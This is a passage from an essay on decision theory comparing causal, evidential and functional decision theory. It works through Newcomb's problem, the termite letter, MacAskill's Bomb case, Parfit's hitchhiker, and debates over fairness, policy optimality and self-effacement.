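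A follower of any theory could excuse its failures by saying that the problem rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this excuse only when there is separate evidence that the successful theory is bad. Their alphabetical rule gives bad answers in most other problems, and EDT gives what they consider a bad answer about smoking. They think nobody has comparable evidence against a theory that recommends taking one box and also smoking, so a two-boxer who calls its success a reward for irrationality is assuming what she has to prove. She can also argue from dominance, but functional decision theorists reject that argument's premise about what to hold fixed.

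A better reply for the two-boxer is to compare only people who had the same opportunities. As Spencer and Wells argued, one-boxers usually have better opportunities. If step 3 applies only to people with equal opportunities, it doesn't support one-boxing. In separate work, Wells used the argument against evidentialists. He claimed that in one problem they foreseeably end up poorer than causalists with the same opportunities, so evidentialists are the ones who must explain why they aren't rich. Ahmed replied that Wells had not described a problem in which this is true.

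It is hard to agree on who has the same opportunities, as the termite letter shows. Suppose that 10% of houses have termites, whatever theory their owners follow. Evidentialists pay $1,000 whenever the letter comes, which is whenever their house is sound. Causal and functional decision theorists never pay. The average losses are:

Evidentialists: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $100,900

Everyone else: 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

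All the owners ran the same risk of termites, and the evidentialists ended up $900 poorer. But an evidentialist who has received the letter can compare herself with other recipients. The evidentialists among them have sound houses and lose $1,000 each, while the others have termites and lose $1,000,000 each. In his reply about Mary's bets, Ahmed argues that someone with specific information shouldn't be guided by averages over a wider group, which favours this second comparison. A causalist will object that the recipients are a biased sample, since the blackmailer selected them partly by whether they would pay.

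With transparent boxes, the narrower comparison favors causalists. Suppose 1,000 followers of FDT and 1,000 followers of CDT face the 99% predictor. The followers of FDT take only the large box if they see that it is full, and both boxes if it is empty.

| | Followers of FDT | Followers of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Find the large box full | 990 people get $1,000,000 each | 10 people get $1,001,000 each |
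| Find it empty | 10 people get $1,000 each | 990 people get $1,000 each |
| Average | $990,010 | $11,000 |

In each of the first two rows, followers of CDT do at least as well as followers of FDT. The CDT followers are still poorer on average because so many of them find an empty box.

Schwarz thinks the rows matter more than the average. He told a reader of his blog that a better test of a theory is whether it gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however they came about. By this test, selfish followers of CDT generally do better. He admitted that he couldn't prove his test was the right one. Functional decision theorists prefer the average because they think how an agent decides determines which row she is in.

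Schwarz does think the average is useful for designing agents. An engineer who wants an agent to do well over its lifetime should care how often it will find a full box or attract a blackmailer. But the best design depends on the agent's surroundings. If someone offers good options to followers of CDT and only bad ones to followers of FDT, the engineer shouldn't build a follower of FDT.

### Problems that count as fair

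Yudkowsky and Soares agree that any theory can be made to lose. A mind reader might give $1,000,000 only to people who would two-box in Newcomb's problem, or only to people who follow EDT. No theory can beat all the others in every problem, so they compare theories only on fair problems. They informally define a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They report that they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival.

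Schwarz points out that Newcomb's problem is fair on some readings of "depends" but not on others. If the word means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT in fair problems, and evidentialists will consider that the right test. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the agent's winnings also depend on the contents of the opaque box, which she can't influence. If it covers whatever depends on the output of her decision function, Newcomb's problem is fair and FDT does well in it, but only someone who already found FDT attractive would choose that reading. Schwarz calls this reading "tailored to FDT" and doubts that FDT does best in every fair problem even if we accept it.

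The definition also seems to include a game that Yudkowsky and Soares find intuitively unfair and want to exclude. In this game, someone has a copy of an agent who follows FDT, and punishes anyone who does the same thing as the copy. The punishment depends only on what people do, but the original agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing the agent's result with that of a causal decision theorist who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They acknowledge that they have no general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another.

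Schwarz describes a different case in which he thinks FDT does worse than CDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, his father would probably have had none, and the man would not exist. He would rather be miserable than not exist, so FDT recommends that he have children. A follower of CDT in the same position has no children and lives a better life.

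A reader of Schwarz's blog objected that the case needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned the same way, since otherwise nothing explains why the first of them had a child. The reader added that if fathers and sons merely tend to choose alike, following FDT still makes a person more likely to exist. Schwarz replied that he saw no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better in this case. Among the people who exist, they are worse off. Finding an advantage for FDT would require counting the children whom followers of CDT never had, and average winnings don't determine whether to count them.

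In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill complains that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing their measure of success. Sometimes they measure what an agent gets over her lifetime, and sometimes what she would average if she faced one problem repeatedly. Elsewhere they refer to her expected utility without specifying when she calculates it. With transparent boxes, which theory does better depends on when she does so. The functional decision theorist has the higher expected utility before she looks, but once she has seen the million, she gets $1,000 less than she could have.

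MacAskill also thinks the claim is circular, because the theories calculate expected utility differently and each does best by its own calculation.

Demski replied to MacAskill that the claim is precise if success means policy optimality. He conceded that Yudkowsky and Soares should have defined fairness rigorously for at least a simple setting. He thinks single-player games are such a setting, because nobody can write a rule in them that punishes the player for following a particular theory. This removes the vagueness about fairness for a large class of problems. A causal decision theorist can accept this definition of success and still ask why an agent who has made an observation should care what was optimal before she made it.

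### What to hope for in a daughter

Yudkowsky and Soares also argued that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT. This test has some appeal as a neutral standard, since a loving parent cares how the daughter's life goes rather than which theory wins.

MacAskill answers that what a parent should hope for depends on what the world is like and on what the parent knows. Suppose a long-dead predictor has left boxes for the parent's daughter. If the parent doesn't know what they contain, he hopes she follows EDT or FDT, since he would then expect her to find the million. If he has looked inside and she hasn't, he hopes she follows CDT, because she will then get $1,000 more from those boxes. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed any other theory.

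He adds that if she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT, but if he knew that she didn't have it, he would hope that she follows CDT. One reader found this baffling, because once the daughter is born, she either has the gene or doesn't, and her decision theory makes no difference to that. The reader would hope that she had no desire to smoke, but wouldn't hope that she followed EDT. The reader would also want her to follow FDT even if the parent already knew what was in the boxes, and dismissed the burning as unfair.

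These disagreements arise because hoping is a response to news. A parent can be glad to learn something about his daughter because it is a sign of her good fortune, without thinking that it causes that good fortune. So a test based on hope already leans towards an evidential standard. If the parent is instead choosing which textbook to give her, a causal decision theorist will ask whether the predictor has examined the daughter yet, which is also what the theorist would ask a precursor agent. The daughter test therefore still requires us to choose whether to judge a decision theory by the good news it brings or by its good effects.

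### The bomb

MacAskill proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that he thinks every decision theory should satisfy. It applies only when an agent is certain what situation she is in and what she will get from each option. She should then choose the option that gives her the most. Since nothing is uncertain, he argues, she doesn't need a theory of expected utility. CDT and EDT satisfy the principle, but FDT does not.

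His example is called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs her $100. Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if the prediction was Right, and put nothing there if the prediction was Left. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases, and left a note explaining that the prediction was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left.

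The agent is the last person in the universe. She is happy and knows that no one will ever predict her choices again, so she has no reputation to protect and no future blackmailers to discourage. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends Left because if her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have taken Left too, and the box would be empty.

Treated as a policy, Left is very cheap. Write B for the amount of money she would consider as bad to lose as burning to death. Then the expected costs are:

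Take Left: B ÷ 10²⁴

Take Right: about $100

Taking Left is the better policy unless B is more than $10²⁶, which is far more money than exists. But once she sees the bomb, she knows she will die if she takes Left and can avoid this by paying $100 to take Right. Policy optimality therefore favors Left, while Guaranteed Payoffs requires Right. FDT recommends Left, which MacAskill considers worse than anything that EDT or CDT recommends.

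Someone might object that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything she sees, so Guaranteed Payoffs never applies. MacAskill answers that she can be certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover cases of near certainty. This seems right, since few people would find Left more attractive because of a tiny chance that the bomb was a hallucination.

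Demski thinks an agent who takes Left and complains about the bomb is like a gambler who took excellent odds and complains about losing. Before she saw the boxes, her odds of doing better than an agent who would take Right were a trillion trillion to one. He also thinks a decision problem should include some way of predictably putting agents into it. Under the rules of Bomb, agents who take Right almost always face a bomb, and agents who take Left almost never do. With the same boxes and bomb but no predictor, FDT would recommend Right. For CDT and EDT, the predictor makes no difference once the agent has seen the bomb.

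But the agent in Bomb, unlike a gambler whose dice have landed, can still save her life for $100. Another reader of MacAskill's critique, who worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky and Soares, gave a closer analogy. A good predictor offers a bet on a fair coin, paying $2 if the player wins and asking for $1 if she loses. Nobody can force her to pay, but the predictor pays out only if he expects that she would have paid had she lost. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, and a policy of backing out is worth nothing. If she loses, then under Guaranteed Payoffs she should keep her dollar, but many people would feel that she ought to pay. A causal decision theorist can explain this feeling by saying that she gave her word, or that people care about being honest, but those reasons are not part of the bet's monetary payoffs.

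Several readers pointed out that Parfit's hitchhiker raises the same difficulty. Once the hitchhiker is safe in the city, paying the driver gets her nothing, so Guaranteed Payoffs forbids it. MacAskill can accept this, since he thinks the rational disposition may produce irrational acts. But people who believe she should pay can't also accept Guaranteed Payoffs as a constraint on every plausible theory.

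One reader suspected that Bomb seems convincing because people have trouble reasoning about tiny risks. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 and had one chance in a trillion trillion of burning them to death, though they take far greater risks every day. The reader suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and letting the predictor err more often. With an error rate of 1%, a policy of taking Left costs an average of $10, and a policy of taking Right costs about $100. An agent who sees the fine in Left must still choose between losing $100 and losing $1,000. FDT's recommendation to take Left no longer sounds insane, but she still loses $900 more by following it.

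Another reader remarked that the predictor's error rate is so small that someone who sees the bomb has more reason to think she is misinformed about the predictor than that it made a mistake. Suppose she had initially thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that the predictor puts a bomb in Left whatever people do. Then the policy of taking Left is better only if B is less than about $100 billion, instead of $10²⁶. Someone who dreads burning to death enough could then take Right without abandoning policy optimality. An agent who is sure of the rules still faces the conflict, but this kind of doubt may explain why the recommendation seems even worse than it is.

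Yudkowsky and Soares accept similar conclusions in less exotic cases. In one, a blackmailer starts a computer program that will publish an incriminating secret unless the victim pays $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost the victim $1,000,000. It would also incriminate the blackmailer, so she runs the program only if she expects to be paid, but she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, less than the $1,000 cost of always paying. So FDT recommends refusing even after the threat has arrived, and victims who follow it sometimes lose $1,000,000 that they could have saved for $1,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, refusing would cost more on average than paying, and FDT would recommend paying.

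### What the simulated agent sees

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, noticed a gap in the description of Bomb. In a reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he asked whether the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left or an empty box. The answer changes which policy is best:

| Policy | The simulation sees a bomb | The simulation sees an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left whatever she sees | Free, but she burns once in 10²⁴ cases | Free, but she burns once in 10²⁴ cases |
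| Take Right if she sees a bomb, and otherwise Left | Costs $100 almost every time | Free, but she pays $100 once in 10²⁴ cases |

If the simulation sees an empty box, it takes Left under either policy, so the predictor leaves the box empty. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a mistake, and she loses nothing by having a policy of taking Right. Policy optimality and Guaranteed Payoffs therefore both favour Right here, and they conflict only if the simulation sees the bomb.

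In that version, the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Some defenders of FDT think this makes Left sensible, because if she is the simulation, her choice determines whether the real person faces a bomb. Wei Dai pointed out that this gives her a reason to take Left only if she cares about the real person. If she cares only about whichever of the two she is, she should take Right. Left will burn her if she is the real person, and if she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so it doesn't matter to her which box she takes.

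Updateless decision theory can't represent this kind of selfishness. It assigns value to whole histories of the world, without marking anyone in them as "me", so an agent who follows it cares about her copies as much as about herself. Wei Dai thought this was a problem if the theory is meant for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but not if it is meant for machines built without them.

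Another reader replied that even a selfish person would, before opening her eyes, commit to taking Left. Wei Dai agreed, but observed that if she hadn't, she could say that taking Right was now rational for her. He didn't know how to answer her unless someone could show that her values were mistaken. So the case for Left needs an earlier commitment, concern for copies, or an argument that she should act as if she had committed.

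The predictor might also forecast the agent's choice without creating anyone who could wonder whether she was real. A critic who restated the objection to FDT in 2026 added that an agent knows she is conscious, and that the story can specify that the simulation is not. A functional decision theorist can respond that if the agent reasons from her own consciousness and the simulation can't, the two may choose differently, and then the simulation would be a poor guide to her choice. But this response doesn't apply to every forecast, since some reliable ones may not need a simulation.

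The critic's own example doesn't depend on confusion about who is real. Someone puts everyone in the world into a deep sleep. A predictor then works out, with 99.9% accuracy, whether each person would painfully cut off her own leg thirty years after waking, for no benefit. He wakes only the people who would. Everyone values being awake far more than a leg. By the standard of policy optimality, a person who has been awake for thirty years should therefore cut off her leg. The critic thinks this is crazy because the person is already awake, and cutting off her leg can't make that more likely.

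Functional decision theorists object to the phrase "for no benefit", since people who would cut off a leg are the ones who get to wake up. The critic answers that when the agent picks up the knife, she knows everything that will follow, and none of it is good. The case has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, with a leg in place of the $1,000 and a predictor in place of the driver. Someone who would pay the driver but keep her leg must explain why she treats the cases differently. She might point out that the driver wants the money and has in some sense earned it, while nobody gains from the loss of a leg. That is a reason to distinguish the cases, but gratitude to the driver plays no part in the argument from policy optimality.

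### Two principles that conflict

In an online exchange in 2019, defenders of CDT and FDT argued about two general principles instead of particular cases. The first is that it is never rational to make a decision that will definitely make things worse. The second is that the correct theory should not be self-effacing, meaning it should not tell people to stop following it.

The first principle resembles Guaranteed Payoffs but covers more cases if "worse" means worse than what the agent would have got by choosing differently, holding the past fixed. A one-boxer in the original Newcomb's problem doesn't know what is in the opaque box, so Guaranteed Payoffs doesn't apply to her. But she knows she is getting $1,000 less than she would by taking both boxes. So on this causal reading, EDT satisfies Guaranteed Payoffs but sometimes makes things worse. A functional decision theorist could accept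 the same principle but read "would have got" differently, and say that taking one box makes things much better. People can therefore use the principle to compare the theories only if they agree on the causal reading beforehand.

With that reading, Parfit's hitchhiker shows why no familiar theory satisfies both principles:

1. Once the agent is safe in the city, a theory that never recommends making things worse tells her not to pay.
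2. In the desert, a theory that cares about the results of adopting a way of deciding tells her to become someone who will pay.
3. If she does, she has stopped following the theory that tells her not to pay.

CDT and EDT both satisfy the first principle in this case, but both are self-effacing. FDT recommends paying, so it gives her no reason to become a different sort of agent, but it violates the first principle. A theory could satisfy the first principle without being self-effacing if it forbade her ever to change how she decides. She would then die in the desert, and nobody defends such a theory.

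FDT isn't immune to self-effacement either. In the world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, any theory that gives weight to survival, including FDT, recommends giving up FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems. For example, when an agent who follows FDT receives the blackmailer's letter, she doesn't want to switch briefly to CDT, because she thinks an algorithm that switched would attract more letters. So the second principle favours FDT only if FDT's defenders restrict the principle to fair problems, which they haven't yet defined.

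The table shows how the verdict changes with the standard, using the causal reading of "worse" and assuming that the simulation in Bomb sees the bomb.

| Standard | Case | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Average winnings of everyone who faces the problem | Newcomb's problem | EDT and FDT |
| Average winnings of people with the same boxes | Newcomb's problem | CDT |
| Average losses of all homeowners | Termite letter | CDT and FDT |
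| Average losses of people who get the letter | Termite letter | EDT |
| Policy optimality | Bomb | FDT |
| Guaranteed Payoffs | Bomb | CDT and EDT |
| Don't make things worse | Parfit's hitchhiker | CDT and EDT |
| Don't be self-effacing | Parfit's hitchhiker | FDT |

Defenders of CDT in the 2019 exchange thought making things worse was the more serious fault. They compared CDT with utilitarianism, which can also be self-effacing but which most philosophers don't consider refuted for that reason. One participant admitted having little beyond intuition to support this ranking of the principles.

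Defenders of FDT answered that things go worse under a general policy of never making them worse, which is why CDT recommends that its followers switch to Son-of-CDT. They asked why a causal decision theorist who accepts this should keep CDT's verdicts for predictions made before the switch. She can reply that the principle of never making things worse applies to the switch too. Becoming someone who pays drivers doesn't make things worse at the time, but paying one later does. Her position is consistent, but like Parfit in the story of the robber, she must say it was rational to make herself act irrationally.

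One participant suggested that there may be no single correct standard. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining voters' rankings of three or more candidates can satisfy a short list of attractive conditions. People responded by choosing different voting methods for different purposes instead of looking for the true one. Perhaps "rational" similarly combines several properties that usually go together, such as never making things worse and being worth adopting, but in Newcomb's problem a theory can have one without the other. On this view, both sides could agree that CDT has the first property and that FDT is a better general policy, and there would be nothing left to discover about which theory is correct.

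Others replied that people often discover a conflict between two of their beliefs about a thing without concluding that the thing doesn't exist. For example, someone who thinks that maximising happiness is always right and torture is always wrong may realise that these beliefs could conflict in an emergency. She will usually give up one of them and still think that some acts are right. Similarly, a person could give up the belief that the correct decision theory endorses itself and still believe that there is a correct theory.

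This reply shows that the conflict doesn't rule out a correct theory, but it gives no reason to think there is one. A defender of FDT in the exchange asked what could make "don't make things worse" correct. It can't be that following the principle is always useful, because in the desert it is fatal. If people just care about not making things worse, then it is one value among others, and someone who cares more about surviving the desert could reasonably give it up. Defenders of the principle can say that it is a basic truth about rationality that needs no further ground, but a functional decision theorist can say the same of self-endorsement.

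A person who believes no decision theory is correct still has to act. If she is choosing how to live from now on, or writing a program that predictors will examine later, followers of all these theories will mostly give her the same advice. They disagree about what she should do if she has made no preparations and finds herself looking at the bomb. She has to take one of the boxes, and being told that Left was the better policy and Right is the better act doesn't help her choose.
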